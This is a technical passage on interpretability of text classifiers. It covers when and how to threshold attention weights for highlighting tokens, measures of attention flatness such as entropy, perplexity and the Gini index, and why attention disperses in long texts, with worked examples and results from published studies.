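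In detection tasks, where one of the two labels means that something is absent, highlighting can be limited to texts in which the classifier detects it. Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, tested this with four attribution methods, none of them based on attention, whose scores they rescaled to sum to 1. With a cut-off tuned on toxic posts, the gradient method Integrated Gradients left only 7.0 percent of the non-toxic posts in one collection free of highlights. Highlighting only posts that the classifier judged toxic raised this to 81.3 percent. It also lowered agreement with human marks on the toxic posts from an F1 of 54.0 to 46.7 (out of 100), in part because toxic posts that the classifier missed now had no highlights.

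Salemi and colleagues used the same switch with attention and reached an F1 of 0.601. When they replaced the classifier's decisions with the true labels, the score rose to 0.808, so much of the error came from misclassifying whole comments. The switch does not help with a sentiment classifier, because a reader may want evidence for a negative label as much as for a positive one.

### Soft attention and a cut-off of one half

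Rei and Søgaard (2018), in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling*, changed the attention layer so that it could leave a text without highlights. They wanted to label individual tokens with a network that had seen only sentence labels in training. In their view, softmax suits translation because the exponential function encourages the network to favour one source word for each output word. A sentence to classify can contain several relevant tokens or none. They therefore replaced softmax with soft attention, which first gives each token its own score between 0 and 1:

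sᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−eᵢ))

The layer then divides these scores by their sum to get the attention weights, αᵢ = sᵢ / (s₁ + … + sₙ), and averages the token vectors as before. The highlighting rule applies a cut-off of 0.5 to sᵢ, the score before division. In the two-token example, raw scores of −5 and −3 become 0.01 and 0.05, so neither token is highlighted, while raw scores of 2 and 4 become 0.88 and 0.98, so both are.

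The classification task alone does not determine where the soft scores lie relative to 0.5, which Rei and Søgaard call a natural boundary, because the classifier uses the scores only after dividing them by their sum. Three tokens with scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 get the same attention weights as three tokens with 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The classifier therefore computes the same average and makes the same prediction, but a threshold of 0.5 highlights one token in the first case and none in the second.

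Two additional penalties during training supply what is missing. For a sentence with label y, which is 1 if the sentence belongs to the class of interest and 0 if not, they are

(smallest sᵢ)² and (largest sᵢ − y)²

The first penalty pushes at least one token's score towards 0, on the assumption that not every token is relevant. The second pushes the highest score towards 1 if the sentence is in the class, and towards 0 if it isn't. For a sentence with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the first penalty is 0.04, and the second is 0.01 if the label is 1 or 0.81 if the label is 0. Rei and Søgaard multiplied both penalties by 0.01 and added them to the classification error. The training uses no human annotations of tokens, but the penalties do include assumptions about what a good highlight looks like.

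Rei and Søgaard compared soft attention with a gradient method on the same trained network. The gradient method scores each word by the size of a gradient, which measures how strongly the word's vector would have to change to make the sentence's label negative. Gradient sizes have no fixed range, so they highlighted words that scored more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for their sentence. This rule can highlight a word even when all the scores in a sentence are similar, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the differences between scores, and a word only slightly above the rest can pass the threshold. Rei and Søgaard had expected the rule to highlight nothing in such sentences.

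The tests covered four tasks on three datasets. CoNLL 2010 contains sentences with marked expressions of uncertainty, such as "may" or "either … or". The FCE collection consists of essays by English learners, with the errors marked. The third dataset contains tweets with marked positive and negative phrases, and Rei and Søgaard treated each sentiment as a separate task. They averaged every result over five training runs.

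Besides F1, they reported mean average precision (MAP), which depends only on the ranking of the tokens. To compute it for one sentence, we go down the ranking, note at each correct token what share of the tokens so far were correct, and average those shares. If the correct tokens are in first and third place, the result is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. The table gives both measures on a scale from 0 to 100, along with the F1 of a network that had trained on token labels:

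| Task | F1, soft attention | F1, gradients | MAP, soft attention | MAP, gradients | F1, trained on token labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty (CoNLL 2010) | 73.26 | 16.18 | 87.86 | 80.38 | 79.08 |
| Learner errors (FCE) | 28.27 | 21.65 | 47.79 | 44.52 | 34.76 |
| Negative phrases in tweets | 19.23 | 16.90 | 54.37 | 50.96 | 37.02 |
| Positive phrases in tweets | 30.45 | 27.92 | 56.45 | 53.89 | 42.24 |

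Soft attention outperformed gradients on all four tasks by both measures. On uncertainty, it reached 93 percent of the F1 of the network trained on token labels, probably because a sentence in that task counts as uncertain when it contains an uncertain expression. The penalties suited the tweets less well. Rei and Søgaard noticed that the detector for positive sentiment often gave a high weight to words like "disappointing", which are good evidence that a tweet is not positive. Such a highlight may be faithful, but it counts as an error when annotators marked only positive phrases.

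How well a cut-off of 0.5 works also depends on the encoder. Soft attention on top of a transformer can give nearly every token a score close to 1, in which case the cut-off highlights almost the whole text.

### A good ranking with a bad cut-off

On the uncertainty task, soft attention leads gradients by 57 points in F1 but by less than 8 in MAP. The F1 gap is so large because of precision, the share of highlighted tokens that are correct, which was 77.48 percent for soft attention and only 9.13 percent for gradients. Recall, the share of correct tokens that are highlighted, was slightly higher for gradients, at 71.42 percent compared with 69.54 percent. For every correct token in the data, the gradient rule highlighted about 7.8 tokens and soft attention about 0.9.

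Much of the F1 gap therefore comes from the cut-off, since the gradient rule marked too many tokens from a fairly good ranking. Many of its errors were probably in sentences that contained no uncertain expression. Rei and Søgaard cite a finding that only about 19 percent of the sentences in a set of biomedical papers contained one. If that share holds for the test data and the gradient rule made errors at the same rate in every sentence, removing the highlights from sentences without an uncertain expression would raise its precision from 9 to about 34 and its F1 to about 46. That would close half the gap without changing any token's score. This rough estimate assumes a perfect judgement of which sentences are uncertain.

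Rei and Søgaard also tested a much simpler method, which had the same problem. It scored words by how often they, and the short phrases containing them, appeared in uncertain sentences. Its MAP was 81.78, slightly better than that of gradients, but its F1 was only 26.59. On the other three tasks, soft attention beat gradients by between 2 and 7 points in F1 and about 3 in MAP, so the cut-off explains much less there.

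Tuning the threshold does not always fix the mismatch. On the same uncertainty data, Bujel and colleagues found almost equal MAP for RoBERTa's best attention head (79.82) and LIME (78.44). But with a tuned threshold for each, the attention head reached an F1 of 25.64 and LIME 57.14. This is likely because attention weights sum to 1 in every sentence, including the many with no tokens to highlight, while LIME's scores can all stay near zero.

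The number of highlights can also hide the differences between methods. For each dataset, Mihaila made every standard method mark as many tokens as the average rationale in the training data contained: 3 for film reviews, 9 for hate speech and 15 for sentences with grammatical errors. Many of the ungrammatical sentences were so short that 15 tokens covered nearly all of them. On that dataset, averaged last-layer attention found every token that people had marked, but only 21 percent of its highlights were correct. Twelve methods had F1 scores between 0.323 and 0.356, all lower than the 0.387 from marking tokens at random. F1 scores obtained this way are of very little use for judging which method ranks tokens best.

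Anyone comparing two sets of highlights should therefore also check a ranking measure such as MAP and the number of tokens each method marked. The cut-off still matters to someone reading a single set of highlights, because a good ranking doesn't help if the display colours eight words when one would be enough.

### Thresholds for pairs of sentences

Thorne, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference*, extended the approach from single sentences to sentence pairs. In natural language inference, a classifier decides whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In one of their examples, the premise "Children smiling and waving at a camera" and the hypothesis "The kids are frowning" have the label "contradiction". The e-SNLI dataset contains such pairs and the words that people considered essential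 to the label.

Their network reads the two sentences separately and scores each token by comparing its vector with the final vector of the other sentence. The rule highlights a token if

tanh(raw score) ≥ τ

Since the raw scores in this network are never negative, tanh maps them into the range from 0 to 1. This doesn't change their ranking, so any τ corresponds to a cut-off on the raw scores. For instance, a τ of 0.5 requires a raw score of at least 0.55. The raw scores don't have to sum to 1, so the rule can leave a sentence without highlights.

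Thorne and colleagues chose their settings on human-marked pairs that they had set aside. They looked for a high F1 on the hypothesis without much loss of classification accuracy, which was about 81 percent. The human marks had a larger role here than in Rei and Søgaard's work, although the network still trained only on the labels of the pairs.

They also added three penalties. One penalises entropy, which is highest when all weights are equal. The other two, adapted from Rei and Søgaard, push the largest weight in each sentence towards 1 and the smallest towards 0. For pairs labelled "neutral", people had marked nothing in the premise, so the target for the largest premise weight is 0. Because the weights sum to 1, they cannot all be 0, so this penalty can only push them towards equality, which works against the entropy penalty. This may be one reason why the penalties helped so little with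 premises.

| Method | F1, premise | F1, hypothesis | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention with threshold | 19.56 | 39.89 | 0.01 |
| Attention with threshold and all three penalties | 22.18 | 57.78 | not given |
| LIME | 53.72 | 61.58 | 64 |
| Anchors | 27.14 | 58.03 | 10 |
| Network trained on the human marks | 55.70 | 65.41 | 0.02 |

Anchors replaces words to find a set of tokens that keeps the prediction the same. With the penalties, attention came close to Anchors and LIME on the hypothesis but did very badly on the premise. Thorne and colleagues report that highlighting every token gives a precision of 18.5 on the premise and 35.2 on the hypothesis. Recall is then 100, so F1 is about 31 on the premise and 52 on the hypothesis. Highlighting the whole premise would have agreed with people better than either version of attention, and highlighting the whole hypothesis would have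 beaten attention without penalties.

LIME explained the same network that produced the attention weights, so it is hard to attribute LIME's much better score on premises to what the network had learned. Removing premise words evidently changed the output in ways that matched the human marks, but the attention weights did not show this. Thorne and colleagues suggest that single-sentence penalties are poorly suited to a task that depends on comparing words, such as "smiling" and "frowning", across two sentences.

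LIME gave the better result but was much slower. Thorne and colleagues put the difference at about 1,000 times, and their rounded timings imply even more. The gap was smaller in Mihaila's tests in 2026, where LIME explained 0.12 texts per second and averaged attention explained 19.23, a ratio of about 160. Waiting a minute for an explanation is reasonable for one disputed decision, but not for every message that passes through a spam filter.

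## Recognising a flat distribution and what it does to the threshold

Suppose a second classifier also labels "the plot was thin but acting superb throughout" as positive, but gives all eight tokens nearly the same weight. The table compares its weights with the peaked ones from the earlier example. The shade columns show how dark each word would look in a display that shades words from 0 for the smallest weight in the text to 1 for the largest.

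| Token | Peaked weight | Shade | Flat weight | Shade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.1270 | 1.00 |
| plot | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.1240 | 0.14 |
| was | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.1260 | 0.71 |
| thin | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.1240 | 0.14 |
| but | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.1270 | 1.00 |
| acting | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.1235 | 0.00 |
| superb | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.1240 | 0.14 |
| throughout | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1245 | 0.29 |

The average threshold is 0.125 for both classifiers. It highlights "thin" and "superb" for the first classifier, and "the", "was" and "but" for the second. The weights of these last three words exceed the threshold by at most 0.002, and "the" has only 3 percent more weight than "acting", the word with the least.

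Neither the highlighted text nor the stretched colour scale shows how small these differences are. The scale makes "the" and "but" as dark as "superb" was for the first classifier. If the display coloured each word by its weight divided by the mean, all eight values would lie between 0.98 and 1.02, and the words would look the same.

Differences this small can hardly have affected the prediction. In a classifier with one attention layer, each token adds its weight times the evidence in its vector to the total evidence. The absolute deviations of the eight weights from 0.125 add up to 0.010. If no token's evidence is larger than 4 in either direction, setting every weight to exactly 0.125 would change the total evidence by at most 0.04, and the probability of "positive" by at most one percentage point.

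### Why the average threshold fails

To see the general problem, write each of the n weights as the mean plus a deviation:

αᵢ = 1/n + δᵢ

The weights sum to 1, so the deviations sum to 0. The rule highlights token i if αᵢ > 1/n, which is the same as δᵢ > 0, so only the sign of the deviation matters. If we divide every deviation in the peaked example by 1,000, the weight of "superb" falls from 0.45 to 0.1253 and that of "thin" from 0.20 to 0.1251, but the rule still highlights exactly these two words.

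When the weights are nearly equal, the signs of their deviations from the threshold may be little more than noise. If each deviation is as likely to be positive as negative, the rule highlights about half the text, or about 90 tokens of a 179-token film review. If one sign is more common, the rule can highlight anything from one token to all but one.

If all the weights are exactly equal, the rule highlights no tokens, or all of them if ties count as passing. Rounding can also change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, adding ten copies of 0.1 one after another gives slightly less than 1, so the computed mean is slightly below 0.1 and all ten tokens pass.

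Bujel and colleagues found flat attention in practice when they put a soft attention layer on top of RoBERTa. One excerpt from their uncertainty data contains "may" and "seems", which express uncertainty, but the layer gave all fourteen tokens a score of 0.99, including the comma. If we divide the scores by their sum to get attention weights, the average threshold separates tokens by differences too small to show in two decimals.

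Such differences contained little information about which words people had marked. Ranking the test set's tokens by soft attention score gave a MAP of 20.04, compared with 14.15 for random scores. The model still classified sentences about as well as an ordinary RoBERTa, with an F1 of 86.25 against 86.66, so its F1 alone could not show that the highlights were poor. On two collections of learner errors, the same design ranked tokens clearly better than chance.

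### Why standard deviations do not solve the problem

A cut-off at 1.5 standard deviations above the mean has the same weakness, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the differences between the weights. Suppose seven tokens have a weight of 0.1249 and the eighth has 0.1257. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.00026, so the eighth token is 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. "Superb", with its weight of 0.45, was only 2.4 above. With eight tokens, no weight can be more than 2.6 (the square root of 7) standard deviations above the mean, and a token reaches that maximum whenever the other seven weights are equal and lower, however small the difference.

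None of the flat weights in the first table crosses the cut-off, which happens to be what Rei and Søgaard expected of similar scores. "The" and "but" just miss it, at 1.49 standard deviations above the mean, because they tie for the highest weight and this raises the standard deviation. Whether any token passes depends on the pattern of differences between the weights, so similar scores don't guarantee that none will.

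In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) list six criteria for measuring how far a few values hold most of a total, several of them borrowed from the study of inequality. One, Rising Tide, requires that adding the same amount to every value make the distribution count as more equal. For example, if everyone receives a trillion dollars, the old differences in wealth hardly matter. Measuring scores in standard deviations from the mean doesn't meet this criterion, because adding a constant to every score leaves those distances unchanged.

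Dividing the standard deviation by the mean corrects this. The ratio is 1.06 for the peaked weights and 0.002 for the seven-and-one example. It describes the whole text, and we could use it to decide whether to highlight anything. The number of standard deviations describes only a token's position within the text.

### Measures of flatness

Most measures of flatness start from entropy, which is

H = α₁ log₂(1/α₁) + … + αₙ log₂(1/αₙ)

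in bits. It is 0 when one token has all the weight and reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when all the weights are equal. The perplexity, 2 to the power of H, is easier to interpret, because it is the number of equally weighted tokens that would have the same entropy. The peaked example has an entropy of 2.37 bits and a perplexity of 5.2, so its eight weights are as spread out as about five equal ones.

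*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) measures an explanation's complexity as the entropy of its scores, after converting each score to its share of their total magnitude. An explanation that scores every feature equally is complex by this measure. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, apply the same measure to highlighted tokens and add that even the few highest scores need to differ from one another to be easy to understand. A flat distribution is therefore a problem for the reader even when the scores describe the model correctly.

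We can test which measures are comparable between short and long texts by dividing each weight in the peaked example by ten and repeating the pattern ten times. The 80 tokens then have the same mix of large and small weights as the original eight.

| Measure | Peaked, 8 tokens | Same pattern, 80 tokens | Flat, 8 tokens | If all weights are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 2.37 | 5.69 | 2.9999 | log₂ n |
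| Perplexity | 5.17 | 51.7 | 7.9995 | n |
| n minus perplexity | 2.83 | 28.3 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Entropy divided by log₂ n | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.99997 | 1 |
| Perplexity divided by n | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.9999 | 1 |
| Gini index | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.006 | 0 |

Entropy and perplexity both grow with the length of the text, so a single cut-off for either would be meaningless. Subtracting the perplexity from the number of tokens, n, gives 0 for equal weights at any length, but with unequal weights the difference still depends on length. Its maximum is n − 1, and it grows tenfold when the same pattern of weights repeats ten times.

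Dividing the entropy by its maximum puts every text on a scale from 0 to 1, and recent work often does this. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the scaled entropy to study language models as they learn to solve mathematical problems. Each new token in an answer can attend to more positions than the one before, which by itself would raise the entropy, and the division removes that effect. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) uses the scaled entropy to compare explanations of documents with different numbers of words, and treats a value near 1 as a nearly uniform spread.

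Even on the common scale, values from texts of different lengths aren't fully comparable. Repeating the pattern ten times raises the peaked example from 0.79 to 0.90, and repeating it to fill a discharge summary of about 1,850 tokens would raise it to 0.94. With a cut-off of 0.85, the short text would count as peaked and the two longer ones as flat, although all three have the same mix of weights.

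Perplexity divided by n avoids this, and so does the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth. To compute the index, we sort the weights from smallest to largest, so that α₍₁₎ is the smallest:

G = 1 − 2 × the sum over k of α₍ₖ₎ (n − k + ½) / n

Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures, and only the Gini index met all six of their criteria. One criterion, Cloning, requires that a measure stay the same when all the values are duplicated. They concede that this criterion is debatable for some purposes. Cloning suits the average threshold well, because that threshold also highlights the same share of tokens when a pattern repeats.

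Readers without a background in statistics may find it clearer to count the tokens needed to reach a fixed share of the attention, as Li and colleagues also do. Half the attention goes to two of the eight tokens in the peaked example and to four in the flat one. As with perplexity, we have to divide this count by n before we can compare texts of different lengths.

### Flat attention in customer chats

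Freeman, Merriman and colleagues (2018), in *Paying Attention to Attention*, dealt with flat attention in a customer service application. Customers of two airlines chatted with automated assistants, and after each customer message a classifier decided whether to transfer the chat to staff. The classifier was a version of Yang and colleagues' hierarchical attention network whose upper attention layer weighted the customer's messages instead of a document's sentences. Its F1 for detecting chats that needed a transfer was 81.3 out of 100.

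The staff member taking over would see the earlier turns shaded by their attention weights. This was meant to help them find the problem quickly, since the customer had to wait while they read. If all the turns had nearly the same weight, the shading was no help and the staff member had to read every turn.

Freeman and colleagues measured flatness as n minus perplexity, where n is the number of turns, and called the attention weights uniform if the result was at or below a chosen cut-off. The data contained 7,754 chats, of which 1,268 had a transfer label. With a cut-off of 0.5, the weights counted as uniform at the point of transfer in 20 percent of the labelled chats.

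They rejected the cut-off of 0.5 because it would also count the weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 as uniform, even though the last turn has three times the weight of each of the others. The perplexity of these weights is 2.59, which is only 0.41 below the maximum of 3. To find a better value, they inspected 100 randomly chosen chats for each of several cut-offs. When the difference was below 0.18, the weights looked uniform to them 90 percent of the time, so they chose that value. This classed 138 chats, or 10.9 percent, as uniform.

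Even a threshold of 0.18 is rather high for chats this short. Weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 give a difference of 0.17, so they count as uniform although one turn has half the attention. In a chat with two turns, weights of 0.3 and 0.7 also count as uniform. Chats in the full dataset averaged 3.4 turns, so cases like these could be common.

The same cut-off would be very strict for long texts. In a discharge summary of 1,858 tokens, the weights would count as uniform only if they typically differed from the mean by 1.4 percent or less. Using n minus perplexity for tokens therefore requires a new cut-off, preferably one that changes with length.

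For the uniform chats, Freeman and colleagues built a substitute display from the history of the attention weights. The classifier ran again after every turn, and the weights often changed along the way. In one chat, the first two turns had clearly different weights until the third arrived, at which point all three became equal. The substitute display gives each turn one third of the full colour for each of these conditions that it meets:

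- The arrival of the turn changed the weights from uniform to non-uniform, or the reverse.
- The arrival of a later turn changed this turn's raw attention score, before the softmax, by at least 0.095.
- The turn's raw score changed by at least 0.124 per step on average, from its arrival to the end of the chat.

The possible levels are therefore 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. In a six-turn chat about a reservation, the display gave level 1 to "whats the status of reservation # ggkk98" and level 0 to the opening message, "existing reservation". Computing the levels took 0.9 milliseconds per chat on a laptop, which mattered because the customer was waiting. Freeman and colleagues had ruled out LIME partly because it could add a noticeable delay.

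The tables that compare the two displays can be misleading because they list the original attention as 0.33 for every turn, in chats with six and seven turns. These values are display levels. Attention weights sum to 1, so six equal weights would be about 0.17 each.

Three reviewers who had never used the assistants rated the substitute display from 0 to 10 for how well it highlighted the turns that influenced the transfer. They saw the 85 of 138 chats that the network had classified correctly. The mean rating was 6, which Freeman and colleagues describe as adequate. The reviewers did not rate the original attention display, so the study cannot show how much better the substitute was.

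Freeman and colleagues also report that none of the chats counted as uniform at the 0.5 cut-off with the substitute levels. But any method that gives turns different levels will make a display less uniform, whether or not it picks the right turns.

The ratings measure plausibility. The study did not test faithfulness, for example by removing the darkest turn and checking whether the classifier would still transfer the chat. The display may not be faithful, because it shows how earlier weights changed, while the network made its final decision with the final, nearly equal weights. A turn whose score changed a lot in the middle of the chat did not necessarily have more influence on that decision.

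One of their examples shows how the display could still help developers. In a chat about travelling with pets, the display gave a high level to "live animal embargos". Freeman and colleagues suggest that the classifier reacted to the word "live", because customers who want a transfer often ask for a "live" representative. If so, the display revealed a fault in the classifier, but they did not test this by changing the word. The method also needs input that arrives in steps, as in a chat, so it does not suit a film review, which arrives all at once and has no comparable history of attention weights.

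### Checking for flatness before highlighting

A simpler response to flat attention is to measure the flatness first and, if the weights are too even, show the text unhighlighted, with a note such as "no token stands out". This takes almost no extra computation, because all the measures above need only the token scores.

The check should use the same scores the reader would see. In the earlier example with ten positions, two special tokens had 70 percent of the attention. The entropy divided by its maximum is 0.73 for all ten positions, but 0.95 for the eight words after we drop the special tokens and renormalise. A check on the raw weights would not have shown how evenly the words share the remaining 30 percent.

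How flat the attention looks also depends on how we combine heads and layers. The entropy of head-averaged weights is never lower than the average entropy of the heads. In the earlier example of four heads that each favoured a different token, every head had a perplexity of 2.6, but their averaged weights had the maximum of 4, so both are worth measuring. For layers, Saifullah and colleagues compared 13 explanation methods on tasks such as classifying scanned documents and reading receipts. Raw attention was among the methods with the most concentrated scores, while attention rollout was one of the two with the least concentrated. The same classifier could therefore fail a flatness check with rollout and pass it with raw attention.

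A single measure for the whole text can also miss one important token. Suppose one token in a text of 1,000 has a weight of 0.01, ten times the mean, and the rest have equal weights. Perplexity divided by n is 0.986 and entropy divided by its maximum is 0.998, so both measures indicate an almost flat distribution. The largest weight divided by the mean is therefore worth checking too. This ratio is 10 here, 3.6 in the peaked example and 1.02 in the flat one. A reasonable check would withhold the highlights only if the overall measure is close to its value for equal weights and the largest weight is close to the mean.

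The cut-off for calling a distribution flat has to be set for each classifier. Freeman and colleagues arrived at 0.18 by inspecting the weights for a sample of texts and choosing the value that best separated the ones that looked flat. This procedure is easy to repeat for other classifiers, preferably with a measure that doesn't depend on length and a sample that includes both short and long texts. It only calibrates the cut-off to what looks flat to people, so it cannot show that the highlights above the cut-off are faithful.

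A recent study of images offers a precedent for measuring how flat attention is before deciding how far to trust it. In *From Saliency to Discriminability*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models that rank candidate images by how well they match a text query. They wanted to save computation by discarding the parts of the images that did not affect the ranking, and attention weights are a common way to choose which parts to discard. In each of the model's 36 layers, they measured how much better the weights agreed with the parts' contribution to the ranking than a random order would. Agreement was higher in layers where attention was more concentrated (a correlation of 0.87).

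Their method therefore relies less on attention in layers where its entropy is closer to the maximum. If a layer's attention were completely uniform, the method would use only a different score, based on each part's relevance to the query and how much it differs from the other images. Someone explaining a text classifier could likewise switch to another attribution method when its attention is flat. But the correlation comes from comparing layers of one model on a ranking task, so it doesn't establish that concentrated attention faithfully explains a text classifier's decisions.

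The score that Liu and colleagues calculate from attention is closely related to the average threshold. For a token with weight α, it is

α log(nα)

or 0 if that is negative. The logarithm is positive only if α is above 1/n, so exactly the tokens that pass the average threshold get a positive score. Unlike a highlight, the score also depends on how far they are above it. With logarithms to base 2, "superb" scores 0.83 in the peaked example, while "the" scores only 0.003 in the flat one. Without the cut at 0, the scores of all the tokens would add up to log n minus the entropy, which is itself a measure of how far the weights are from uniform.

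This advantage disappears if a display rescales the scores so that the highest-scoring word always gets full colour, because "the" would then be as dark as "superb" again. Liu and colleagues rescale the scores within each layer, so they need the separate adjustment for entropy.

The note also should not tell readers that the classification is doubtful. Galassi and colleagues suggest that the attention distribution could indicate the model's confidence, because nearly uniform weights may mean that the text contains nothing useful for the task or that the model failed to find it. However, Liu and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which attention entropy alone only weakly predicted correct answers. The flat classifier of Bujel and colleagues was also about as accurate as the ordinary one.

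It also should not tell them that every word mattered equally. If all five words of "the food was not good" had a weight of 0.20, "not" would still contribute 0.80 to the result and "good" only 0.20. A more accurate note would be "the attention weights do not single out any word", which leaves open whether another method would.

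## Why attention flattens, and what sharpening it achieves

When attention is flat, showing the text without highlights is honest but leaves the reader without an explanation, so developers may prefer to sharpen the attention. Whether the sharper weights explain anything depends on why the original ones were flat. Averaging over heads can produce flat scores even when every head is sharp, so this is the first cause to rule out. The weights themselves can be flat because the encoder has spread the evidence over all the tokens, because the task does not need attention, or because the text is long.

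### When the encoder has spread the evidence

An attention layer affects the prediction only if the token vectors differ in the evidence they provide. A contextual encoder can remove those differences, because every vector can carry information from the whole text. Ordinary training does not require the vector for "the" to stay neutral in "the food was not good". If all five vectors end up with the same evidence for "negative", every set of attention weights gives the same prediction.

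We can check for this by applying the output layer to one token's vector at a time, as if that token had all the attention. Before the final softmax, the output for the whole text is the attention-weighted average of these single-token outputs, as in the earlier worked example.

In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder applied this check to two-class classifiers with a BiLSTM encoder, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions. On news articles, a single token gave the predicted class an average probability of 0.89, where 0.5 would be neutral. The average was 0.71 for film-review sentences and 0.57 for hospital summaries of patients with anaemia. With an average as high as 0.89, few tokens in the news articles can have been neutral, so even words like "the" must often have indicated the class predicted for the whole article.

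Deeper encoders may spread the evidence further. Tutek and Šnajder replaced the trained attention weights with equal ones in a classifier that separates messages about baseball from messages about hockey. Its F1 fell by 9.8 points with one BiLSTM layer, by 0.9 with two and not at all with three. They describe these results as far from conclusive, but Bujel and colleagues give the same explanation for the flat soft attention they found on top of RoBERTa, whose base version has twelve layers.

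### When the task does not need attention

Attention can also be flat in a classifier without a contextual encoder. Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, trained a model whose attention layer worked directly on word vectors with no information about neighbouring words. They divided each attention score by a scaling factor before the softmax. A very small factor magnifies the differences between scores, so one token gets almost all the weight, while a very large factor makes the weights almost equal. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent.

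| Scaling factor | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews | Baseball or hockey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.3 | 55.5 | 54.8 |
| 1 | 74.4 | 79.5 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 82.2 | 89.2 | 92.8 |
| 100 | 81.2 | 89.3 | 92.8 |
| 10,000 | 79.6 | 89.3 | 92.8 |

Attention with almost equal weights scored 2.6 points lower than attention with a factor of 10 on the short sentences, and no lower on the longer texts. Extremely sharp attention did little better than guessing.

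The model could do without attention because the word vectors already contained the evidence for the class. Words typical of positive texts acquired strong evidence for "positive" and neutral words stayed near zero, so a plain average of the two usually gave the correct class. But the attention scores became misleading. With a factor of 100 on the review sentences, words typical of positive texts had lower attention scores than neutral words. An average threshold would then tend to select the neutral words, even though the prediction came from the others.

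A classifier needs attention weights when the evidence is weak and sits in few tokens. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2025) analyses a mathematical model of this case. Every token vector contains random noise, and in positive texts a few tokens at random positions also contain a fixed signal. Averaging 100 tokens divides the noise by about 10, the square root of 100. If 50 of the tokens contain the signal, averaging only halves the signal, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about five times higher than in a single token that contains it. If only one token contains the signal, averaging divides the signal by 100, and the ratio falls to about a tenth of its value in that token.

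Barnfield and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of signal tokens, a classifier based on averaging needs a signal that grows with the square root of the text's length, while an attention classifier can work with one that grows only with the logarithm of the length. By this reasoning, attention should help little with a film review full of praise, but a lot with a discharge summary that mentions the decisive diagnosis once.

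If a task does little to push attention away from equal weights, the starting values can determine whether the weights stay equal. In Tutek and Šnajder's early experiments with dot-product attention, the weights always ended up uniform, and changing them afterwards did not affect the F1. They solved the problem by drawing the query's starting values from a standard normal distribution instead of using their software's default. They suspect the small default values had made the attention scores too similar to tell apart.

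### When the text is long

Length makes every weight smaller, because the same total has to cover more tokens. How much smaller depends on the spread δ, which is the difference between the highest and lowest raw scores. If the highest score is m, every other score is at least m − δ, so the softmax denominator is at least exp(m) + (n − 1) exp(m − δ). Dividing exp(m) by this gives a limit on the largest weight:

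largest α ≤ 1 / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−δ))

A token reaches the limit if all the others have the lowest score. With a spread of 2, the limit falls as follows:

| Tokens | Largest possible weight | Mean weight | Largest divided by mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.125 | 4.1 |
| 68 | 0.099 | 0.015 | 6.8 |
| 500 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 7.3 |
| 1,858 | 0.0040 | 0.0005 | 7.4 |

A fixed cut-off of 0.10 cannot highlight any token in a text of 68 tokens or more. The average threshold doesn't have this problem, because the largest weight can be seven times the mean at 500 tokens, and this maximum ratio rises with length towards exp(2), or 7.4. The average threshold is less useful when the spread is small. With a spread of 0.02, no weight can be more than about 2 percent above the mean at any length.

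*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that transformers cannot escape this shrinkage, because the spread of their raw scores cannot grow without limit. A transformer has a finite vocabulary, so its input vectors come from a finite set. Its feed-forward steps are continuous functions and its attention steps only take averages, so the vectors stay within a bounded region however long the text becomes. The raw scores are therefore bounded too. In a long enough text, every weight of every head that attends to the whole text falls below any positive value we choose.

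An input may have to be very long before attention must flatten. Veličković and colleagues gave the language model Gemma 2B a computer program of about 4,000 tokens and found an average spread of 5.7 across its heads, with a range of 2.3 to 14.8. At that length, the formula allows a largest weight of 0.07 for a head with the average spread, but more than 0.99 for the head with the widest. Some heads could therefore still be sharp at lengths that few classifiers handle.

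Later work often calls this effect dispersion. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro et al., 2025) defines complete dispersion as entropy divided by its maximum approaching 1 as the text grows. By that definition, the peaked eight-token example disperses completely if the text grows by repeating the same pattern of weights, even though the average threshold keeps highlighting the same quarter of the tokens. Dispersion is a problem for a model that must retrieve one fact from a long document, but it does not by itself make the average threshold meaningless.

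One remedy is to multiply the raw scores by a number that grows with the logarithm of the text's length. *TabICLv2* (2026) describes a version called Scalable Softmax, in which each head learns its own constant. If the spread is 2 at 8 tokens, scaling raises it to about 6 at 500 tokens. The largest possible weight then falls from 0.51 to 0.44, whereas without scaling it would fall to 0.015. Other analyses had recommended slower or faster growth. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) reconciles them by showing that the right rate depends on how many tokens score close to the highest one. Too little scaling leaves these tokens with similar weights, and too much makes the entropy collapse.

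### Telling the causes apart

In a classifier with one attention layer before the output, we can tell the three causes of flat attention apart by dividing the largest weight by the mean weight and measuring the evidence in each token's own vector.

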